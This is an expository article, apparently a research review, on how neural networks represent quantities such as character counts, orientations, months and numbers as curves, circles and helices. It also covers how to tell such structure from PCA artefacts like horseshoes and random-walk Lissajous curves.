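The last arrangement has the shortest vectors but uses a whole dimension for every count. It also handles errors poorly, because the vector for 41 is as different from the vector for 42 as from the vector for 140. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. Haiku's estimate of the characters remaining covers a smaller range than the count does, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is why the estimate needs only two dimensions.

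### What a later layer can do with a circle

A layer reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a fixed matrix. If a quantity lies along one direction, this can only stretch or shrink it, and adding a fixed vector can shift it. If the quantity is an angle on a circle, a matrix can rotate it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta\\ \sin\theta\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos(\theta+\varphi)\\ \sin(\theta+\varphi)\end{pmatrix}$$

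The same weights add $\varphi$ to every angle. A line can also be shifted by a constant, so the circle has an advantage only when the network has to compare two quantities that both vary, as Haiku's boundary heads do. If the character count $c$ and the line width $w$ lay on straight lines, the heads' dot product would multiply the two and would never peak as the count grew.

The score $2wc - c^2$ peaks at $c = w$. To compute it with a dot product, the network needs $c^2$ as a separate coordinate, and the points $(c, c^2)$ lie on a parabola. The representation of the count therefore has to be curved, but it need not be a circle.

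### Where the ripples come from

Haiku's curve also ripples, a pattern engineers call ringing. Gurnee and colleagues trained a separate probe for each count from 1 to 150 and plotted each probe's response at every count. The response falls on either side of the probe's peak, then partly recovers further out. The vectors for the counts show the same pattern. Their similarity is positive for neighbouring counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts further apart still.

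A ring of eight points shows why one number can take several dimensions. Suppose each point should have a similarity (dot product) of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with the other five. In the table of these similarities, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This makes the table a circulant matrix.

The eigenvectors of a matrix are the vectors that it only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which it does so. For a circulant matrix, the eigenvectors are waves. Take a wave that repeats $k$ times round the ring, with the value $v_j = \cos(\pi k j/4)$ at point $j$. Multiplying it by the similarity matrix gives

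$$v_j + \tfrac12 v_{j-1} + \tfrac12 v_{j+1} = \left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{4}\right)v_j,$$

because $\cos(a-b)+\cos(a+b) = 2\cos a\cos b$. The wave keeps its shape, and the same is true of the matching sine wave. The eigenvalues are therefore 2 for the constant wave, 1.71 twice for one repeat, 1 twice for two repeats, 0.29 twice for three, and 0 for four. For any other circulant pattern of similarities, the eigenvectors are the same waves and only the eigenvalues change. They are the pattern's Fourier coefficients, which measure how much of each wave it contains.

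Reproducing the similarities exactly takes seven dimensions, one for each nonzero eigenvalue. With fewer dimensions, the approximation with the smallest total squared error in the similarities keeps the waves with the largest eigenvalues. The results for five and three dimensions follow.

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended similarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In five dimensions | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
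| In three dimensions | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.18 |

In five dimensions, the similarity falls to zero, goes slightly negative and then turns positive again. The negative and later positive values are unintended. They appear because a sum of a few slow waves cannot drop sharply to zero and stay there. In three dimensions, the points are also harder to tell apart, since points two steps apart have a similarity of 0.25.

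The coordinates of the points in five dimensions show the ripple directly:

$$\mathbf{x}_j = \left(0.5,\ \ 0.65\cos\tfrac{\pi j}{4},\ \ 0.65\sin\tfrac{\pi j}{4},\ \ 0.5\cos\tfrac{\pi j}{2},\ \ 0.5\sin\tfrac{\pi j}{2}\right)$$

The point goes around the smaller circle twice for each trip around the larger one. If you plot the larger circle flat and use one coordinate of the smaller circle as height, you get a ring that rises and falls twice.

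A linear map can still shift points along this rippled ring. A matrix that leaves the first coordinate unchanged, rotates the larger circle by 45 degrees and rotates the smaller by 90 degrees moves every point to the next one. This works because the five dimensions include both the sine and the cosine of each wave. If the network dropped the last sine, no matrix could make the shift, because the missing coordinate is not a weighted sum of the other four. Haiku's boundary heads can slide its rippled curve along itself for the same reason.

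Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples without calculating eigenvectors. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same alternating similarities. In three dimensions the curve looked like the seam of a baseball, much like the curves that Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years. Ripples therefore seem to be a general result of packing many distinguishable points into few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues note that the same effect can be described in terms of individual features, as interference between features in superposition.

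This derivation starts from the similarities that would be useful to a network, but it does not show that their usefulness is why training produced Haiku's curve.

### The same shapes from word statistics

Text alone can supply the pattern of similarities. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models such as word2vec learn from how often words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, the dot products of the learned vectors approximate

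$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

The co-occurrence score is positive for two words that appear together more often than chance predicts and negative for two that do so less often. Karkada and colleagues found that the score for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March score about the same as June and August. The table of scores for the twelve months is therefore approximately circulant, and the model learns Fourier modes for the same reason as in the eight-point example.

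In real text, the excess falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two months. From this, Karkada and colleagues derive the radius of the circle on which the point goes round $n$ times a year, which is proportional to

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the excess falls, on a scale where the whole year has length 2. With $\sigma = 1$, the second circle has about half the radius of the first and the third about a third. A plot of the first two principal components therefore shows a plain circle, and the ripples appear only in further dimensions.

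Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve made of waves that do not complete a whole number of cycles over the range. Karkada and colleagues compared both predictions with embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The shapes matched well. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, which so many articles discuss that those years stand out from their neighbours. The theory does not usually predict the curves' absolute size, because real co-occurrence tables violate one of its simplifying assumptions.

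The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a date from a curve. The probe approximates a straight line by adding up waves, and each additional wave improves the approximation. For a quantity with one coordinate, the bound on the probe's squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves it uses.

In the most surprising experiment, the researchers changed the table so that every pair of months appeared to occur together only as often as chance predicts, which removed all direct evidence about their order. In embeddings of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski", for instance, occurs more often with December than with August, and such associations place the months relative to each other. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number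 words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. As the number of seasonal words grows, so do the eigenvalues for the yearly waves, and the 144 altered entries therefore matter less.

These results explain well why models contain circles for months, but they also make a circle weaker evidence that the model uses it. The embedding model never calculates which month comes five months after November. Its circle comes from the text it was trained on, so a language model could have one for the same reason and never rotate it. Karkada and colleagues expect language models to use such shapes, and cite other studies in which they do. Their theory also fits months better than it fits Haiku's character count, because no token names that count.

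### Arcs and waves that an ordering produces

Principal component analysis (PCA) only rotates the data and drops dimensions, so it cannot bend a straight line. If a PCA plot shows a curve, the original points do not lie on a line. The plot is much weaker evidence that the curve's particular shape means anything, because almost any family of points that changes gradually produces arcs and waves.

Statisticians call the most common case the horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the United States House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often the two disagreed, adjusted so that large distances counted for less. They used multidimensional scaling, which places points in a few dimensions so that the distances between them match a given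 table. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

A reader might take the second dimension of each horseshoe for a second political issue. But Diaconis and colleagues reproduced the shape from a model in which a party's members are evenly spaced along a single line from left to right. With the true distances, the method would return that line. With the adjusted distances, a member at position $x$ between 0 and 1 gets approximately the coordinates

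$$\sin\big(3.67\,(x-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(6.39\,(x-\tfrac12)\big),$$

each multiplied by a constant. The first rises along most of the line and the second rises and then falls, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. The similarity that produces it falls off exponentially with distance, as it does in Karkada and colleagues' theory for years.

Diaconis and colleagues saw a similar picture when they applied PCA directly to the votes, so the adjustment is not the only cause. Their model suggests another. Each bill divides the line at some point, and members on opposite sides vote differently. Moving along the line therefore changes one vote after another. Each change is a step perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the path keeps turning even though only political position varies.

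A random walk in many dimensions does nearly the same, because its steps are almost perpendicular to one another. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that the $k$th principal component of such a walk is a cosine wave with $k$ half-cycles. Plotting two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the smooth looping path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. A simulated walk of 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves very closely.

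A few components also capture most of the variance in a random walk. The variance along the $k$th component is proportional to $1/k^2$, so the first accounts for about 61% of the total, the first three for 83% and the first six for 91%. Haiku's 95% for six components is only slightly higher, so it is weak evidence without the accompanying experiments. In most of Sinii and Balagansky's open models, three components account for over 93% of the variance, which is further above the 83% expected from a random walk.

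This problem also arises in neuroscience. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's demonstration that PCA finds oscillations in signals that are merely smooth, or that are copies of one brief signal shifted in time. They warn that very different datasets can have the same principal components, so one cannot tell from the components what produced the data. Specialised methods can have similar faults, and one designed to find rotations in brain activity has found them where there were none.

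Interpretability researchers have made the same mistake, according to *the purposeful drunkard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It describes plots of a network's activations from layer to layer in which the first component rose steadily and the second rose and then fell. People had taken the two components for separate processes, one growing with depth and the other peaking in the middle layers. But each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a random walk would produce the same picture. One commenter cautioned against dismissing every such curve, because when a process does have stages, the curve's turning points can line up with them.

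In all these examples the order is real. Neighbouring members of Congress vote alike, and neighbouring points on a random walk are close together. The mistake is to treat the arch or the loops as a further discovery. A researcher who averages activations for each year from 1900 to 1999 has chosen an ordered quantity, and should expect a smooth curve if the model represents neighbouring years even somewhat similarly.

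### Evidence beyond the plot

The easiest way to improve a test of whether a curve has a special shape is to compare it with random paths that have the same number of points and change just as gradually. Researchers often shuffle the data instead and check whether the original shows more structure. But shuffling the years removes the resemblance between neighbours, so any gradually changing family, including a random walk, will show more structure than the shuffled data.

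Points left out of the analysis can also help distinguish a smooth curve from a random walk. On a smooth curve, the vector for 1950 should lie almost halfway between those for 1949 and 1951. On a random walk in many dimensions, it misses the midpoint by about 0.7 of a step, because the steps before and after it are nearly perpendicular. This check has to use all the dimensions, since both paths look smooth in the first few principal components. A path that fails can still represent a real quantity, as the votes do, but the failure would show that the smooth curve in the plot is only a summary of the path.

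Activations between sampled points are most informative when researchers put them into the model. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. They also tried tasks such as describing a temperature in words. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly and predictably, and they take this as evidence that the curves are more than geometric artefacts. The result shows that these activations affect the output. But a network's output normally changes smoothly when its activations do, so we would also expect "Wednesday" to give way gradually to "Thursday" if the model had two separate features. Better evidence would be an answer that neither endpoint gives, such as "mild" halfway between the activations for a cold day and a hot one.

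Removing part of the activation can show whether a model depends on it, if researchers also remove a comparable part as a control. Gurnee and colleagues removed Haiku's character-count subspace and found that removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions had no comparable effect. A random walk's principal components would probably fail this test, because the model would not rely on them in particular. But the test shows only that the model uses the subspace. To show that the model uses a circle within that subspace, researchers have to rotate the activations around the circle and check that the answer changes by the matching amount.

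A model's weights provide evidence about its computation that a plot of activations cannot. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the probes for character count and line width by the matrices of three attention heads in Haiku. One head kept the two curves aligned, another matched each count with a larger width, and the third matched each count with a smaller width. All three calculations used the same probes, so the different offsets must come from the weights.

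## Curve detectors in vision models: many detectors or one orientation variable

Some neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 are curve detectors, which respond to curved edges at particular orientations. Since 2020, researchers have described this family as single features, either neurons or autoencoder atoms, and as one continuous orientation variable. They can compare these descriptions in the same network by testing the detectors on curves drawn at any angle and reading every weight between the pixels and the detectors.

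InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neurons at every position in an image. It learned to sort photographs into categories, and its training did not explicitly require it to detect curves.

### Ten neurons and their tuning curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer with 480 neurons. They rotated images that strongly activated one detector and recorded how the others responded. Each neuron had a roughly bell-shaped tuning curve around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped responding, another started.

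The researchers also drew artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. Some of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the training photographs. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness made little difference. Tight curves activated a neuron over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones did, because a tight curve contains more orientations. The range of curve orientations grows from none in a straight line to all of them in a full circle.

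The researchers compared the neurons using radial tuning curves, which show orientation as direction from the centre and the neuron's activity as distance from it. A narrowly tuned neuron traces a petal. The petals of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b were spread around the circle, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons, called double curve detectors, respond to two very different orientations and help fill the gaps. Curve detectors in the two preceding layers also have a weaker second petal 180 degrees from the main one, which the researchers call an echo. The ten detectors in mixed3b have no echoes.

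To check one neuron's behaviour on photographs, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated it. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. Some of the rest came from faint curves he had missed.

The researchers found those faint curves, which a person could easily overlook, by visualizing how much each input contributed to a detector's value before its ReLU. That value is the sum of the previous layer's activations, each multiplied by its weight, plus a constant, so each product is the exact contribution of one input.

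In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 builds curve detectors from earlier line and edge detectors. They also built a network by hand using the same main ideas, and its curve neurons responded to drawings roughly as InceptionV1's do. This is strong evidence that they understood the mechanism, and they reached that understanding by studying neurons.

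### One explanation for a whole family

The ten detectors do nearly the same thing at different angles, so explaining each one separately would be repetitive. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this regularity mathematically. Let $\mathbf{f}(x)$ be the list of the detectors' activations at one position in image $x$, and let $g$ be a rotation about that position. The representation is equivariant if

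$$\mathbf{f}(g\cdot x) = g\cdot\mathbf{f}(x)$$

for every rotation in some chosen set. On the left, $g$ rotates the image. On the right, it reorders the list of activations. If the ten detectors were evenly spaced, turning the image by 36 degrees would move every activation one place along the list.

The weights between two families follow a matching rule. If $T$ rotates an earlier neuron $a$ and a later neuron $b$ by the same angle, then

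$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

The weight therefore depends only on the angle between the two neurons' preferred orientations. In a convolutional network, the connection also has a spatial pattern over neighbouring positions, and this pattern rotates too.

Olah and colleagues illustrate the rule with four early and four later curve detectors, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. An early detector excites the later one with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. If we ignore the spatial pattern, a made-up example could have these weights:

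$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & -2 & -1\\ -1 & 3 & -1 & -2\\ -2 & -1 & 3 & -1\\ -1 & -2 & -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row contains the weights into one later detector. The 16 weights take only three values: 3 for the same orientation, −1 for a quarter turn and −2 for a half turn.

Suppose a curve at 0 degrees gives early activations of 10, 2, 4 and 2, where the 4 is an echo. The weighted sums are 18, −12, −12 and −12, and the ReLU turns these into 18, 0, 0 and 0, which removes the echo. For a curve at 90 degrees, the early activations are 2, 10, 2 and 4, and the later activations are 0, 18, 0 and 0. Anyone who understands one row of weights can work out the other three. With ten evenly spaced detectors in each layer, the 100 weights would have at most ten different values.

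Olah and colleagues compare this to finding copies of one function throughout a program. They found similar families for hue, size and mirror images. They also trained a rough imitation of InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because they had not tuned it, but it learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including the curve detectors.

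The symmetry in InceptionV1 is only approximate. A family may lack a neuron at some orientation, or one neuron's weights may differ slightly from the others', and an explanation of the whole family could miss these exceptions. Researchers also have to find each family first, which Olah and colleagues say can take a lot of work.

### Atoms between the neurons

InceptionV1 might represent the orientations missing between the ten neurons in some other way. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for them with sparse autoencoders, each trained on 5 billion activation vectors. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors. Some of the autoencoders' atoms closely matched known curve neurons, while others responded to the missing orientations.

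An atom can fill a gap because its direction combines many neurons, whose joint activity can distinguish between the two orientations that a double curve detector responds to. The autoencoder split one double curve detector mainly into three atoms, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected the atom for both was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, that atom's maximum activation fell and those of the other two rose.

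This suggests that the double curve detector is a case of superposition. It also shows that the way an autoencoder divides the orientations depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton described the study as a very early report based on examples. The new atoms are also compatible with a single orientation variable, since an autoencoder can place atoms at almost any angle along a smooth curve.

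In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) later built rotation into the dictionary itself. Gorton trained a crosscoder on 32 versions of each image, rather than on several layers as in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The versions are 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, each with and without a mirror flip. The crosscoder receives only the activations for the original image and has to reconstruct the activations for all 32 versions, so each atom contains 32 vectors, one for each version.

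Rotating or flipping an atom only changes the order of these vectors. To compare atoms $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$, Gorton tried every rotation and flip $g$ and kept the best match:

$$S_{ij} = \max_g\, \cos\angle(\mathbf{d}_i,\ g\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

Two atoms for the same shape at different angles can therefore score highly even if their directions in the original activation space differ. Gorton used the scores to draw a two-dimensional map of the atoms, whose clusters largely matched the families researchers had assembled by hand. The atoms of an ordinary autoencoder separated into families less clearly. The vectors inside an atom also reveal its symmetry. Curve atoms matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line atom also matched itself after half a turn.

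Each of these atoms describes how the network's response changes as a shape rotates, so it already represents orientation as a variable, sampled at 16 angles. But Gorton had to choose rotations and flips in advance.

### One block for all orientations

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) looked for a single dictionary entry that covers every orientation. Each entry in their dictionary is a 16-dimensional block, a group of directions that switch on together. One block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. Cammarata, a co-author, wrote Goodfire's defence of single neurons later that year.

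Researchers had already suggested that orientation could be treated as one variable. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes it as a "tuning dimension" of the curve detectors, and Gorton cited evidence that the curve atoms form a manifold. The block allowed Fel and colleagues to measure that manifold's shape. As the orientation $\theta$ makes a full turn, the block's contribution traces a closed curve, which they split into Fourier modes:

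$$\mathbf{m}(\theta) = \mathbf{m}_0 + \sum_k \big(\mathbf{a}_k\cos k\theta + \mathbf{b}_k\sin k\theta\big)$$

The first three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first completes one cycle as the curve rotates through 360 degrees and distinguishes all orientations, including opposite ones. The second completes two cycles, so it has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. The third repeats every 120 degrees.

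The higher modes contribute more to precision than their shares of the variance suggest, as the short circle does in a code with two circles. When the orientation changes slightly, the squared distance a point moves on mode $k$ is proportional to the mode's variance times $k^2$, which gives relative values of 59, 73 and 108 for the three modes. The third mode has only a fifth of the first mode's variance but contributes nearly twice as much to separating neighbouring orientations.

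Fel, Kowal and Byun say in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that some families of neurons repeat every 180 degrees because they read off the second mode. Such a neuron would have two equal peaks, half a turn apart. A neuron that combined the first two modes as $\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta$ would have a peak of 3 at 0 degrees and a smaller peak of 1 at 180 degrees, much like the echoes in the earlier layers.

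But this explanation relies on matching symmetries, not on weights traced from the block to those neurons. Olah and colleagues list line detectors among the families that repeat every 180 degrees, but line detectors have to repeat this way in any code because a line looks the same after half a turn.

### What the null baseline rules out

Any response to orientation can be written as a sum of enough Fourier modes, so Fel and colleagues checked whether the higher modes could come from noise or from the block itself. They kept only the first mode of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same block. They also passed the first mode through the block without noise.

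The table gives each mode's share of the variance in these tests. The last row is a calculation for a family of separate detectors, which the baseline did not include.

| Response | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, before the block | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Baseline: first mode only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
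| Baseline: first mode plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Separate detectors with thresholds | 46.2% | 31.5% | 15.8% | 5.0% |

The block's second and third modes were 470 and 314 times as large as those from noise. The block was active at every orientation, so its output was a linear function of its input and it could not have created new modes. The higher modes must come from InceptionV1's own response.

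That response could still come from separate detectors. For the last row, suppose a detector with preferred orientation $p$ has the tuning curve

$$f_p(\theta) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta-p)-\cos 45^\circ\big),$$

so that it is silent for curves more than 45 degrees from $p$. This is a realistic cutoff, because the neuron that Cammarata studied most closely was near its threshold for some curves about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. The shares are the same for any number of these detectors, and for any spacing between them, because shifting a tuning curve changes where each mode peaks but not how large it is.

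The separate detectors match InceptionV1's response much better than either baseline does. Their higher modes come from the threshold and the ReLU. Without these, each tuning curve would be a plain cosine with only a first mode. Any family of fairly narrow tuning curves would produce higher modes, so the third mode doesn't have to correspond to anything in the images that repeats every 120 degrees. Fel, Kowal and Byun instead call the modes symmetries that the model has learned.

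### Whether the separate detectors are an artefact

Fel and colleagues call the large number of curve atoms "an artifact of the featurizer", meaning the autoencoder, and not a property of the network. They argue that training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for every active atom. The autoencoder can reduce this penalty by covering a curved manifold with many atoms, each active on a short stretch, instead of keeping several directions active along the whole curve.

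Experiments with artificial data partly support this. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that autoencoders trained on points from a circle could keep reducing their loss by covering the circle with dozens of atoms. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, the improvement stopped at about two atoms per dimension, or four for a circle. In mixed3b itself, they found many atoms that pointed in nearly the same direction as another atom. These atoms could be finely covering a manifold, or they could be duplicates.

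The argument is much weaker for neurons. In an appendix, Fel and colleagues cite both the neurons and the atoms as examples of what happens when a method makes the wrong assumption about sparsity. But the ten neurons don't come from the autoencoder. InceptionV1 learned them during its own training, and each has its own preferred orientation and ReLU.

The ReLUs make the neurons more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates, so an account of how the layer computes its output has to include the separate neurons. The weight matrix in the four-detector example is as simple for Fourier modes as for neurons, since it just multiplies the first mode by 5 and the second by 3. The ReLU is simple only for neurons, because it acts on each one separately. For the curve at 0 degrees, it reduces the size of the first mode from 15 to 9 and the second from 7.5 to 4.5, and the new sizes depend on all the modes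 together.

A single orientation also can't describe some images. A full circle could activate all ten detectors at once, and two curves that meet could activate two distant detectors. The list of detectors can describe both cases. A 16-dimensional block may be able to represent them too, but its activity would no longer lie on the curve that Fel and colleagues measured.

The orientation variable explains why the weights repeat from one detector to the next, which a plain list of neurons does not. Most plausibly, InceptionV1 has separate detectors that jointly represent orientation, while the number of atoms and their exact angles depend partly on the autoencoder.

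It is less clear whether later layers use the whole range of orientations or mainly the detectors' peaks, because Fel and colleagues measured the block's activity in response to curves but did not alter that activity. To test this, researchers could set the block's activity to match an orientation between two neurons' peaks, then check whether later neurons respond as they do to a real curve at that angle.

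## Days, months, years and numbers in language models: which geometry the computation uses

Researchers have tested which geometry language models use to compute with weekdays, months and numbers, but no one has yet run this kind of test on the curve detectors. The results show that a model can read a value from one shape and do arithmetic on another.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping the atoms of sparse autoencoders. In the simplest version, they linked every pair of atoms whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected set as a group. They expected this to work because the sparsity penalty encourages an autoencoder to cover a two-dimensional feature with many similar atoms, as with the curve atoms in InceptionV1. To see a group's shape, they reconstructed the activations from its atoms alone and plotted the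 principal components. Weekdays and months appeared in order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

They then asked the models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
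| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a clear circle but does no better than guessing when it has to count through them, so having the circle does not give a model the ability to count around it.

In the two larger models, the researchers tested whether changing a weekday's position on the circle changed the answer. They reduced the activations at the weekday's token to five principal components and fitted a probe that mapped the seven days to seven points on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts, so that nothing else in the activation could identify the original day. They measured the effect as the difference between the logits (the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities)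 of the old and new answers.

In early layers, moving the point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer's activations from a prompt about the other day. It usually did better than swapping in only the five principal components. But this comparison is biased towards the circle, because the five-component swap left the rest of the activation in place, which could still encode the original day.

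In layer 8 of Mistral, the circle from the autoencoder worked nearly as well as the one from the probe. It put the new answer ahead by 2.01 logits on average (odds of about 7 to 1), compared with 2.58 for the probe's circle (about 13 to 1). When the researchers used the same two circles in layer 6, the probe's had almost no effect, but the autoencoder's still gave a lead of 2.32 logits. The researchers take this as a hint that the autoencoder found something closer to the model's own feature.

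They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. To test whether the circle has anything between its seven points, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations from layer 30. The late version of each day lay towards the next day, and the early version towards the previous one. Olah suggested that in-between values like these would favour one continuous feature over seven. But a plot of activations from a layer near the end of the network does not show that Mistral uses the in-between positions.

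The interventions are good evidence that the models read the day from the circle, but weaker evidence about how they add. Any arrangement of seven points that later layers could tell apart would pass the same test, even if those layers converted the day into another form before adding.

### Addition by rotation in a small network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network adds when it really does use rotation. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network places each number $a$ on several circles, at angle $w_k a$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so that the point goes round circle $k$ times as $a$ runs through its range. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of $a$ and $b$ on one of these circles, the network combines them with the identity

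$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and the matching one for the sine. The logit for each possible answer $c$ is approximately a weighted sum of $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ over the circles. Every term reaches its maximum when $c$ is the correct remainder.

The network mainly used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A perfectly precise network would need only one circle, but on one circle the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. With all five circles weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6, because an answer that is nearly right on one circle is usually far off on another.

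Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. This is much stronger evidence than a plot that the network computes with these frequencies. But the network was trained only on a task that required computing a remainder, so a language model might well do something different.

### Several circles for one number

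Language models also place numbers on several circles, but the periods come from the decimal system. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle and 17 on the period-100 circle. The period-2 circle separates odd from even numbers, and the period-10 circle gives the last digit.

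Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, added a straight line to these circles and called the result a generalised helix:

$$\mathbf{h}(a) \approx a\,\mathbf{c} + \sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\mathbf{u}_T + \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\mathbf{v}_T\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}(a)$ is the activation for the number $a$, and the other vectors are fitted to the data. They tested the formula in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by replacing the activation for one number with the formula's approximation of the activation for another. The table gives the largest rise at any layer in the logit of the new correct answer. Every approximation except the circles had nine terms or components.

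| Replacement | $a+b$ | $a-23$ | $a/5$, rounded down | $1.5\,a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles only | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

The polynomial row is evidence that the curve reflects more than the order of the numbers. A polynomial in $a$ also traces a smooth curve, but it does less than half as well as the helix at addition. An ordering alone tends to produce slow waves, which the polynomial can fit, but it cannot fit a wave that repeats every two or five numbers, so GPT-J must be using these fast waves when it adds. The straight line contributes little, since the circles do nearly as well without it. For division and multiplication, the principal components do better than the helix, and Kantamneni and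 Tegmark accept that numbers may have further structure that the helix does not capture.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that GPT-J adds by rotation, much as Nanda and colleagues' small network does. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices that represent the two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for $a+b$, and later layers use it to produce the answer. At some layers, the nine-term helix for $a+b$ accounts for the model's answer better than 27 principal components do.

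### August becomes 8

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does not add by rotation, which would mean going halfway round a circle of twelve months.

Llama's mistakes are the first clue to which geometry it uses. With the months numbered from 1 for January to 12 for December, Llama answers every question correctly when the month plus the number of months to add is 12 or less, but only 55% of questions when the sum is higher. If it were rotating around a circle, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January, because a rotation works the same way from any month.

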